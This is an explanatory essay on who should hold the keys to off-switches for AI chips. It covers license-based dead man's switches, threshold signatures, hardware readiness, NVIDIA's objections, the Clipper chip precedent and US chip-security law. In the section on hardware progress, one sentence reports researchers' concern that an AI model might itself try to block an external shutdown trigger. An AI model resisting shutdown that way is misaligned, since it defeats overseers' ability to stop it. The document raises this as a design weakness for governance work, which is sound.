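# Who should control an off-switch for AI chips: one party, several parties or a threshold of key holders

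## How a chip off-switch works and what its key holders control

An off-switch for AI chips is a mechanism inside a chip that lets someone other than its user stop it from computing. AI chips, also called accelerators, are the specialized processors that data centers use to train and run large AI models. Proposals for off-switches are part of compute governance, a branch of AI policy that regulates computing power because it is easier to find, count and withhold than data or algorithms. Governments already practice a form of compute governance through export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips. Those controls are much less effective after the sale, whereas an off-switch would still work on a stolen or smuggled chip. It would also let governments halt AI training at short notice, for instance if a laboratory discovered that ordinary methods were producing dangerous systems.

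In most designs the chip runs only as long as it receives licenses, which are signed permissions limited by time or by use. Somebody must hold the key that signs them. One agency could hold it, or five governments could each hold a part. The chip might be identical in both cases, but different people would be able to halt the computing or prevent a halt.

### From nonce to halt

James Petrie has published two detailed designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes an off-switch that chipmakers could ship as an update to firmware, the low-level software on a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the check into the circuitry, where it is harder to attack. The later design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as a switch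 that routes data packets. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a data center chip.

The cycle runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the usage allowance in every block is zero, and the logic under the block's control does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the chip's owner passes them to whoever holds the signing key.
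3. If the key holder approves, it signs a license that is valid for that nonce alone and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance.
6. At zero, the block shuts off its piece of logic until another license arrives. With pieces of the chip dead, whatever the rest computes is faulty.

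The nonce is there to stop an owner from feeding the same license to the chip again and again. Petrie puts the chance that a fresh nonce matches an earlier license at about 10⁻²⁵. (That figure assumes 36 trillion earlier licenses. The inputs behind it are a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, drawing two licenses a day for five years, and they actually multiply to 3.65 trillion, so the chance is about ten times smaller still.)

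The same inputs imply two billion licenses a day, or roughly 23,000 a second, which is too many for officials to consider one by one. In practice a machine would sign them, and people would decide which chips stay on its list. Holding a key to AI chips would therefore be like running a continuous service such as a payment network, with occasional instructions to cut somebody off.

A refusal to sign takes effect only once the chip has used up its existing allowance, so the size of the allowance determines how fast a cutoff works. The 2024 design measures the allowance in clock cycles, and its sample license grants 10¹⁵ of them, about a week of running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. The 2025 design counts operations instead of hours, so an owner who expected a refusal could leave chips powered but idle and save the remaining allowance. The 2024 design is more exposed to this kind of hoarding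 because its licenses carry a chip identifier and a serial number in place of a nonce, which lets a regulator sign many in advance and an owner stockpile them. For that design, Petrie proposes that regulators issue more licenses only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its old ones.

Petrie does not specify who should make authorization decisions. A footnote in the 2025 paper treats the question as out of scope but mentions domestic regulators, or countries that have joined an international agreement, as options.

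### Why a missing signature stops the chip

This arrangement is a dead man's switch, like the pedal that brakes a train when the driver's foot comes off it. The chip stops when permission is missing, so no stop signal has to reach it. In the opposite design, a stop command, the chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop.

A stop command is hard to deliver reliably, though it sounds simpler and less intrusive than a dead man's switch. Petrie argues for the dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection, and those are the chips a government would most want to reach. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) went further and called withholding licenses the only reliable remote off-switch, since the owner controls what information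 reaches the device and can block any order to stop. Their proposal, known as FlexHEG, puts a tamper-proof processor next to the AI chip to check and enforce agreed rules, but even that processor cannot act on an order that never arrives, even if the order carries a signature proving it is authentic.

Under a dead man's switch, by contrast, the owner wants the license to arrive and will carry it to the chip by any available means. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that a chip can check a license entirely offline and that its owner can bring in renewals by physical delivery.

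The drawback is that any breakdown on the key holder's side also stops the chips. If an attacker destroyed all copies of the signing key, the chips would be permanently unusable. If somebody cut the connection between the chips and the signing service, the chips would stop when their last license expired. Petrie proposes backups of the key in several places, licenses that last for days, and emergency channels such as satellite links or a courier with a storage device. But a license long enough to keep chips running through a week-long outage could also delay an emergency shutdown by up to a week.

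A stop command would still reach the chips in a known data center with a cooperative operator, but an inspector could also get in and have the power cut. Petrie regards direct physical control as the most straightforward way to govern a data center. The argument for the dead man's switch therefore depends on chips that nobody can visit.

### Dividing one signature among several holders

A public-key signature uses two numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot feasibly work out the private key. The chip stores only the public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds nothing that could be used to make licenses. Petrie's 2025 design fixes the public key in the chip's wiring at manufacture. This prevents tampering,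 but it also gives whoever holds the private key at that time power over the chip for its working life, unless they pass the key on.

A chip can require several parties' consent in two ways. In the simpler one, it stores a public key for each holder and counts the valid signatures on a license. With five holders and a threshold of three, it accepts a license signed by any three. In the other, called a threshold signature, the chip stores a single public key and checks a single ordinary signature. No holder can produce that signature alone, because each has only a share of the private key.

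The shares come from a technique called secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the private key is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it, the key can be the height of a straight line at position 0. If the line rises by 5 with every step, its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 17 and 22, and each holder receives one of them. The first and third holders can see that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step, so they subtract 5 from 12 to get 7. Any other pair can recover the key the same way. A single holder has only one point and cannot tell which line is the right one, because lines of every slope pass through that point. A threshold of three uses a curve with a squared term, which takes three points to determine, and each higher threshold adds another term. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the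 remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share does not even narrow down the possible keys.

With secret sharing alone, the holders would have to combine their shares on one computer to sign, and that computer would then hold the whole key. Threshold signatures let them sign without reassembling the key. In a simplified example, signing means multiplying the private key, 7, by a number computed from the message, say 3, so the correct signature is 21. The first holder computes 2 × 12 × 3 = 72, the second computes −1 × 17 × 3 = −51, and the sum is 21. (The weights 2 and −1 combine the heights at positions 1 and 2 to give the height at position 0.) Real schemes add random masks, because in this example anyone could divide out the known multipliers and recover both the key and the shares. ECDSA, the algorithm in Petrie's main design, is harder to split this way, and its holders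 would need extra rounds of joint computation for every license.

The two methods differ in how easily the rule can be inspected and changed. When the chip counts separate signatures, an inspector can study the circuit and confirm that it requires, for example, three keys out of five. This rule is hard to change, because replacing a holder means replacing a public key on every chip. With a threshold signature, the holders can admit a new member or raise the threshold by issuing new shares among themselves, without changing the chips. The old shares still work together, so enough of the old holders have to destroy theirs that the remaining old shares can't produce a signature. But inspecting the chip can't show whether the key was ever split, so it wouldn't reveal that a government had secretly kept a complete copy.

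### How many can stop the chips, and how many can keep them running

Whichever method the designers choose, a rule of the form "t of n holders must sign" determines both how many holders it takes to issue a license and how many it takes to block one. If r holders refuse, the other n − r can still issue a license as long as there are at least t of them. They fall short once r reaches n − t + 1, which is the size of the blocking group, the smallest group that can prevent a license by refusing to sign.

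For licenses, preventing the order means stopping the chips. For a stop command it means keeping them on. The same signature rule therefore hands out opposite powers in the two designs:

| Rule with five holders | Who can stop the chips if they need licenses | Who can stop the chips by stop command |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5 | any one | only all five together |
| 4-of-5 | any two | any four |
| 3-of-5 | any three | any three |
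| 2-of-5 | any four | any two |
| 1-of-5 | only all five together | any one |

A rule that all five governments must agree can still let one of them act alone, depending on what they sign. If chips need a license signed by all five to keep running, any one government can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign, whereas if all five must sign a stop command, any one can block a shutdown. A proposal for "joint control" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the parties are to sign.

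In the FlexHEG proposal, Petrie and colleagues consider several versions of multilateral licensing, in which chips need a license from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If one license is enough, a stop requires every government to refuse, so a single government can keep the world's chips running. If every government must grant a license, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. Petrie's firmware paper suggests two-thirds of the approved regulators as a possible rule. With nine regulators, that means six signatures, so any four could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

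With n key holders and a threshold of t, it takes t holders to keep licensed chips running and n − t + 1 to stop them. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so no threshold rule can make both hard or both easy. Raising t protects against thieves, because anyone who obtains t keys can issue licenses without the holders' consent, but each increase also lets a smaller group stop the chips, with or without good cause. How likely each kind of failure is depends on the holders as well as the rule.

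Licenses under a 4-of-5 rule and a stop command under a 2-of-5 rule give the same powers to key holders who have made up their minds: any two can stop the chips, and any four can keep them running. The designs differ in how they treat a holder who does nothing. A holder's inaction counts toward stopping the chips under the licenses and toward running them under the stop command, even if every message arrives on time. If one of the five has lost its key or is out of reach, one further refusal stops the chips under the licenses, while two of the remaining four must still act under the stop command.

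### Four choices

A control structure for these chips consists of four choices, and the first is who holds the keys. In the 2024 paper, Petrie advises against letting chipmakers make license decisions because they have a conflict of interest, though they might distribute licenses that others have signed. Chipmakers are hard to exclude completely because, in that firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts any firmware the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer, or a thief who had stolen its signing key, could therefore replace the regulator's key. A list of key holders has to include whoever can change the chip's rules as well as those who sign the licenses. In FlexHEG, where authorized parties can update the rules after sale, the power to update may matter more than the power to license.

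The second choice is how many holders must sign, with the consequences just derived.

The third is how many chips one signature covers. In Petrie's later design, licenses are for individual nonces and can apply to a single block on a single chip, so the key holders can withhold licenses from one data center without affecting others. Petrie also suggests separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if a key is stolen, which would allow different batches to have different key holders. Alternatively, one license could cover all chips, and refusing to issue it would stop them all.

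When nobody signs, Petrie's blocks halt. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a gentler scheme from the research institute RAND, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 percent of its performance. FlexHEG devices could revert to what Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset, which is simple and fairly restrictive but allows some safe uses. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worked out how a chip could slow down by degrees. They simulated an NVIDIA A100, an older data center chip, and cut parts of its on-chip memory system to an eighth of their normal capacity or speed. This reduced performance on typical language-model workloads by up to 80 percent and required only about ten thousand extra storage elements on the chip.

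If chips slow down instead of stopping when their license lapses, a mistaken or abusive refusal to renew it does less harm. But an owner with enough hardware keeps useful computing power, since a hundred thousand chips at 1 percent of full speed can still do the work of a thousand. The length of each license is part of the same choice, because it sets how long the key holders have to fix a mishap before the chips slow or stop.

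### How far the hardware has got

No company sells an AI chip with an off-switch of this kind. Ansari reviewed the literature on 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated each one "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Ansari rates embedded off-switches "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement, the continuing use of such a switch to enforce rules after a sale, has the same technical rating, but Ansari rates it politically "speculative" because many states would not accept a foreign power that can turn off their chips.

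Ansari gives the lowest rating, speculative, to the mechanism that matters most for shared control, multiparty cryptographic approval of training runs. Ansari notes that it has no prototype and that open questions remain about managing the keys, choosing the signatories and dealing with one who does not respond. Training runs are a narrower target than the general operation of a chip, but the signing problem is the same. Cryptocurrency custodians already use threshold and multiple signatures to guard large sums, so the rating should not be read as doubt about the mathematics. But nobody has built an institution to manage these signatures at the speed and volume that millions of chips would need. Better code will not solve the problem of the unresponsive signatory, because under a dead man's switch a holder who fails to answer has the same effect as one who refuses.

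Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari also suspects that 40,000 transistors per security block is a tight limit once designers add protection against attacks that read a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage.

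The newer evidence changes these ratings little. Ma and Forzani (July 2026) observe that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. They simulate the throttle but leave the trigger, including who may use it, to others. They note that if the trigger came from an outside authority, both a human adversary and the AI model itself might try to block it, which is a long-standing weakness of the stop command.

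Commercial tools for monitoring chips are further along than tools for disabling them. In December 2025 NVIDIA stated that its chips contain no kill switches. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, relies on a software agent that NVIDIA describes as read-only, meaning that it collects data and changes nothing on the host machine. On the two newest chip generations, the service can also use a signature from the chip to verify that a processor is genuine and unaltered. A licensing scheme could build on that ability, but much more would be needed to make an off-switch. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the service covered more than 100,000 data center chips in December 2026, after NVIDIA had announced that it would make the tool mandatory for certain cloud providers outside the United States. In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper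 column of November 2026, Sharma knew of no widely documented case of a chipmaker acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

The US Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and notify the government when they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It would not require them to disable the chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defense package, which Congress had yet to pass.

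A law that required off-switches in the circuitry of new chips would not cover chips already in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* expects existing data center chips to stay in operation for a substantial transition period, with their share of total computing power shrinking as new chips replace them. During that period, if key holders refused to sign, the newest chips would stop but older ones would keep running unless their owners had installed a licensing check as a firmware update. Petrie argues that such an update could reach chips already sold if they have certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. Governments could compel owners to install it, or make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases. The firmware check would be more vulnerable to physical attack than one built into the circuitry.

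## The case against building any remote off-switch

NVIDIA, the leading seller of AI chips, rejects the assumption behind every arrangement of keys and thresholds, which is that somebody should be able to stop the chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. At the time, politicians in Washington were calling for kill switches because of chip smuggling. A Chinese regulator had also just summoned the company over suspected backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

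Reber's main objection is that a kill switch would weaken security by deliberately putting a single point of failure into every chip. Engineers protect important systems through "defense in depth", layering safeguards so that no single weakness can bring down the whole system. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in ordinary processors, governments and companies rushed to eliminate the risk, and Reber thinks mandating a kill switch would do the opposite.

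Reber also objects that chip owners could not refuse the switch. Remote wiping on a phone is optional software that the user controls, whereas a switch in the circuitry would be permanent. Reber compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The switch would also harm the United States, because customers would lose trust in US technology.

(Some of the post is aimed at a broader proposal than the one at issue here. Its list of systems that depend on NVIDIA processors includes CT scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles, while the detailed off-switch designs are for data center chips.)

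Castro made a more political argument in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, written in March 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Two other research organizations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, had just proposed that chips should need renewable licenses to keep working. Castro gives the example of a hypothetical Indian company that buys 10,000 chips and resells them to a Chinese firm. NVIDIA or the US government could refuse further licenses, which would make the chips useless. Castro objects that every foreign customer, including those in allied countries, would then have to worry that the US government could unilaterally shut down its computing.

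Castro points out that US officials had recently warned that China might remotely disable connected cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. If they consider that possibility intolerable, Castro argues, they can hardly expect other countries to accept a US off-switch in their chips. Castro adds that the mechanism would raise costs without offering customers anything they want, and that China already had a stock of chips and was quickly developing its own supply.

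The argument about supply has held up less well than the others. In December 2026, The Standard was still reporting that Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in overseas data centers. The security blocks in Petrie's design are so small that the silicon would be cheap, but losing customers could cost far more.

### What remains if the hardware is sound

Between them, Reber and Castro argue that somebody will break into the mechanism, that the people lawfully in charge of it will misuse it, and that its existence will drive buyers away. If the hardware works exactly as its designers intend, how much of each claim still holds?

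Sound hardware would stop attackers from bypassing the lock by tampering with a chip, or from exploiting a circuit flaw to switch off a whole generation of chips at once. But attackers could still target the keys, the people who hold them and the computers that sign the licenses, which are all outside the chip.

An attacker's gain would depend on the design. Someone who steals a key for stop commands can shut down other people's chips, which is the disaster Reber has in mind, while someone who steals a license key can only keep chips running that ought to stop. To shut chips down under a licensing scheme, an attacker would have to disable the signing service, or remove chips from its approved list, and prevent a fix until the existing licenses ran out.

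Dividing the key also weakens Reber's objection about a single point of failure, which is much stronger against one key in one building. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief or saboteur has to defeat three holders.

Misuse by the lawful key holders is different because secure hardware makes it worse. An owner whom the key holder wrongly cut off might find a way around a flawed lock, but a perfect lock would stop that owner just as it would stop a smuggler. In Castro's example, the refusal to sign that disables the resold chips would also disable those of an Indian company that had resold nothing but whose government was in a trade dispute with Washington. No improvement to the chip could distinguish the two cases, because the signature is missing in both.

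The key holder may also become less trustworthy after the chip is sold. The cryptographer Phil Zimmermann raised this worry in 1996 in US Senate testimony, quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. He argued that democracies occasionally elect very bad people and can normally remove them, but that a government with the wrong technical infrastructure could watch every move its opponents made and might be the last one the country ever elected. Zimmermann was talking about surveillance, but his worry about future governments also applies to an off-switch, particularly if the public key is fixed in the chip's wiring, because buyers can't know who will later hold the private key.

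The claim about lost buyers also still holds, because it depends on what customers believe. Sound hardware might even put foreign buyers off more, since they would have no way around the switch. But Castro's role-reversal argument shows only that governments resent a switch that a rival controls, which is less than Castro concludes from it. They might feel differently about one that could not be used without their own signature.

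### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, the US government's attempt in the 1990s to build official access into encryption hardware. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) traces the chip to 1992, when the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls and the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and communications security, hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a significant quantity.

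The White House announced the Clipper chip on April 16, 1993. It would give the public strong encryption, and the government would hold a spare key to every chip, an arrangement called key escrow. Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* described the procedures in 1994. Smid managed the program, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. Each chip had its own permanent key. Each call used a new key, and the chip sent a copy of that key along with the call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Anyone who had the permanent key and a recording of the call could therefore decrypt the copy and listen.

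No single agency was to hold that permanent key. When technicians programmed a chip, a computer split its key into two parts, one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, and one for a division of the Treasury. This was a simple form of secret sharing. In the terms used for off-switches, it was a 2-of-2 rule, because both parts were needed to recover the key. If the key is 1011, for example, one part could be the random string 0110. The other part is then 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random string differ. Comparing the two parts in the same way gives back 1011, but one part alone gives no information about the key.

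Denning and Smid list many precautions around this rule. Officers from both agencies had to be present whenever chips were programmed, but could not program them. In the early phases, the agencies kept the encrypted key parts on floppy disks in safes. Investigators with a lawful wiretap had to send both agencies the chip's serial number and a certification of their legal authority. Officers from the agencies would then bring the two parts to a special machine that combined them. The investigators had to erase the key when their authorization ended, and audit records were supposed to reveal any unauthorized use.

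Blaze recalls the main objections, which critics raised almost immediately. They asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could read, how the agencies would keep thieves out of the key database, and why companies should buy special hardware when software was about to do the job more cheaply. The encryption algorithm was secret, so outsiders could not check it, and many people did not want the government to hold their keys. In 1994 Blaze also showed that people could use the chip's encryption without letting the government read their messages.

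The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the chip, considers the proposal to have been dead by 1996, though the policy behind it lasted somewhat longer. In July 1996 the White House proposed that trusted private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies, and in October it offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they promised to build in "key recovery", the new name for escrow. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop it, but the government gave up on the policy around the end of 1997.

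### Why the government gave up

Jarvis and Martin concluded that the deciding factor in the Clipper chip's failure was most likely the technology industry's argument that foreigners would refuse to buy American products with escrowed keys. They interviewed eleven people who took part in the dispute, including former NSA officials, the co-chair of President Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, and several of the policy's opponents. The interviews tested several explanations, including the common one that the chip failed because of security flaws, which The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* repeats in its summary of Reber's post. Technical criticism probably had a minor effect at most, since the policy continued for three years after Blaze's discovery became public in 1994.

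The interviews took place more than twenty years after the events, and four-fifths of the people Jarvis and Martin approached did not take part. One former NSA official disagreed with the majority, instead crediting court rulings against encryption controls and public anger over privacy. Still, the timing fits the market explanation. In May 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support escrow in its encryption policy, and in October the European Commission rejected it. After that there was little hope of an international system that would let American companies sell escrowed products abroad.

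This history supports Reber's warning about trust in US technology better than it supports the warning about hackers. But the industry's argument was a forecast, and hardly any escrowed products existed for foreigners to refuse. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had looked at it very closely. Baker thought escrow might have been acceptable if the keys for products sold in Turkey, for example, were kept there under the control of Turkish courts, but nobody wanted to try that.

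### How far the comparison goes

Both of Clipper's key holders were departments of the US government and answered to the same president. Splitting the keys between them protected the public against a thief or a corrupt official in either department. It gave much less protection against a decision by the government itself, and it made little difference to a customer in Germany. Clipper is therefore evidence of how foreign customers respond to a key divided within one country, but not of how they would respond if their own government held a part required to use the key.

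If NIST had refused to cooperate, or lost its floppy disks, investigators could not have read the messages, but the telephones would have kept working. Under a 2-of-2 rule for chip licenses, the same refusal or loss would stop every chip, so the central failure Reber feared would be more serious for chips than it was for telephones.

Abuse of an off-switch would, however, be easier to detect than secret decryption. The owner of a data center notices when it stops, while someone whose calls the government has secretly decrypted may never find out. Detection won't undo the harm, but it lets courts, journalists and other governments respond, and whoever controls the switch may hesitate to abuse it if they expect a public row.

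Buyers of AI chips also have fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption did. In 1993 an industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, so a customer who disliked Clipper had plenty of other options. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Jarvis and Martin that encryption products were not that hard to make. Advanced AI chips are extremely hard to make and few companies can supply them, so buyers who resent an off-switch would have more trouble finding another supplier, at least until competitors catch up.

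### Disclosure and its limits

Reber argues that no secret backdoor can be a good one. A supporter of off-switches can agree, because the mechanism does not have to be secret. Clipper, by contrast, depended on secrecy. According to Denning and Smid, the NSA classified its algorithm so that nobody could build a version with the same strong encryption but no government access. Several outside cryptographers examined the algorithm and found no significant risk of a hidden weakness, but everyone else had to trust them. With a license check, only the private key has to stay secret. The chipmaker could publish the circuit design and the signing rule, and buyers could choose experts to inspect both.

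NVIDIA has been open in this way with Fleet Intelligence, its chip-monitoring service, releasing the agent's code so that others could audit it. But software that a customer installs is easier to inspect than billions of transistors, and outsiders can study a published design without learning that a flaw in it was deliberate. Jarvis and Martin give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a widely used encryption standard. Researchers found a weakness in it in 2007, but The New York Times did not report until 2013 that leaked memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had put it there.

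Disclosure answers only the complaint about secrecy. The car buyer in Reber's comparison would still object to the dealer's remote control after learning how it works. An audit can establish who is able to stop a chip, but not whether they will do so without good cause, which depends on the holders and on what restrains them.

### The seller's interest and the cost of refusing

NVIDIA would lose sales if an off-switch scared customers away, while other people would bear most of the harm if dangerous computing could not be stopped. This interest doesn't make its arguments wrong. The software companies of the 1990s had the same kind of interest, and Jarvis and Martin still judge their concern about foreign markets to have been valid. But it is a reason to want independent evidence for the claim about lost buyers in particular, since NVIDIA knows its customers better than anyone and also has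 the most to gain from exaggerating their objections.

Reber's August 2025 post relied heavily on the user's consent, and the monitoring service that NVIDIA announced that December was optional. In November 2026 NVIDIA made the service compulsory for some foreign cloud providers, and expressed confidence in Congress to set limits on which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. NVIDIA has thus relaxed its position on consent, but only for monitoring, and it does not appear to have withdrawn its objection to switches that disable chips.

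NVIDIA may be able to tell that its chips are in a forbidden region, but it has no technical means of deactivating them, as Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Smuggling is a real problem. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In an earlier case, US prosecutors accused two people in California of illegally exporting hundreds of H100s to China. One of their shipments, worth $28.4 million, was supposedly bound for Singapore, but US officials could not find the recipient there.

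NVIDIA told reporters at the time of that case that diverted products get no support, updates or services. This makes smuggled chips less convenient to run, but a capable buyer can manage without the seller's help. Not building an off-switch prevents anyone from abusing one, but it also leaves governments without a way to stop a smuggled chip in a country that won't cooperate.

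## The case for control by one government

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already decides, through export licenses, which foreign buyers may have advanced AI chips, and the simplest way to run an off-switch would be to give BIS the key. If BIS also approved the licenses that keep chips running, the United States would not need to negotiate a treaty, and smuggled chips would stop working even in countries that refused to help. Any government could in theory be the sole key holder, but the most developed proposals are for control by the US government.

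### From export license to operating license

BIS can attach conditions to an export license on who will use the chips and where. Once the chips have left the country, though, it can punish a violation only after discovering it, and the chips keep working in the meantime. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, describes a data center in Singapore that NVIDIA inspected and found in order. When the inspectors came back a week or two later, it was empty.

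The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), one of the two research organizations whose proposals Castro attacked, wanted to close this gap. Its paper *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware is genuine and current and, if the rules require an operating license, that the license is up to date. If either check failed, the module would block the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, much as a software company renews a product key.

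CNAS suggested linking this license to the terms of the export license, starting with chips bound for places where diversion is likely. The key holder could refuse renewal if the owner had acquired the chips in breach of an export agreement or wouldn't take part in a legally required check.

Suppose BIS lets a company in Malaysia import 10,000 chips on condition that they stay in one building, and the chips arrive with operating licenses that last three months. Before the licenses expire, the company has to show that the chips are still there. If it has secretly sold 2,000 of them, it can't show this for those chips, and they stop working when their licenses expire, wherever they are. The other 8,000 get new licenses and keep working. In effect, BIS gets to make its export decision again for chips it could no longer reach by other means.

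RAND published its own version ten days after CNAS and called it offline licensing because the chip can check a license without a network connection. It works much like Petrie's firmware design, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that its meter could count energy, arithmetic operations or data sent between chips instead of clock cycles. Counting data sent between chips would mostly affect large training runs, which spread one job over many processors.

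RAND's scheme lets an unlicensed chip keep about 1 percent of its performance, which may be restrictive enough for export control. A smuggler's customer who paid full price for such a chip would pay about a hundred times the normal price for each unit of computing, so hardly anyone would buy one.

Both organizations saw the license partly as a way to sell more chips. RAND's subtitle, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes the aim as exempting chips from two categories of export control. CNAS proposed that the government reward chipmakers that build the mechanism by giving them better access to foreign markets, including lower-risk customers in China. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* is stricter. It would keep current bans and add restrictions on chips that lack security features.

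A company that current rules bar from buying American chips would have to choose between a chip with an American off-switch and no American chip, and it might well accept the switch. Castro's complaint applies more strongly to customers in allied countries, who can already buy chips without a switch and would gain nothing from one.

### Where US law stands in December 2026

No US law yet requires AI chips to have an operating license. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. Shortly before, Reuters had reported that Foster was planning a bill with rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper license. The act would require only the tracking. Foster, who cosponsored it, said in the talk that it included only a study of time-limited licenses.

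Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* from the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, meaning a reliable way to verify whether they have been diverted. Periodic visits by auditors would count, as would a system in which the chip answers signals that reveal its location. A second rule would require reports to BIS whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

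Commerce would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more in which it could make them compulsory, so if the act became law this December, the stronger requirements might not arrive until the end of 2030. They could conceivably include operating licenses, given how Foster described the study. But the act itself, as Infobae reported, would only let officials locate a diverted processor, which would keep running.

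In early December 2026 Congress had not yet passed the defense package that includes the act, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass too. Eastland reported that the bill had changed little in the negotiations.

The technical argument against the act has weakened too. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had agreed in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

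Location checks matter to an off-switch because they can give a regulator grounds for refusing to renew a chip's license. Foster intends to add the license requirement in 2027 with a stricter bill, which would make advanced chips verify that they have an operating license before connecting. The new Congress may be more receptive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that anger over NVIDIA's dealings with China is bipartisan. However, Congress reduced Foster's first proposed licensing mandate to a study, and the text of the second is not public.

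### The chipmaker as key holder

CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licenses. The manufacturer would be quicker, since it already signs the firmware. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it makes customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of their processors. Instead of building a signing service, BIS could make the manufacturer's export licenses conditional on it renewing and refusing operating licenses as BIS directed.

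NVIDIA set up a similar arrangement, but without an off-switch, before Congress had passed the Chip Security Act. On November 30, 2026, it decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to NVIDIA, the software lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA imposes the check, and the government uses the results.

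With a switch on the same lines, the chip would check NVIDIA's signature but couldn't tell whether BIS had approved it, so NVIDIA would be the real key holder. The government could fine NVIDIA or block its exports, but it couldn't stop a chip that NVIDIA had decided to license. Petrie expects a manufacturer to be reluctant to deny licenses because of the bad publicity. Money is also at stake. Eastland reports that NVIDIA made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months ending in October 2026.

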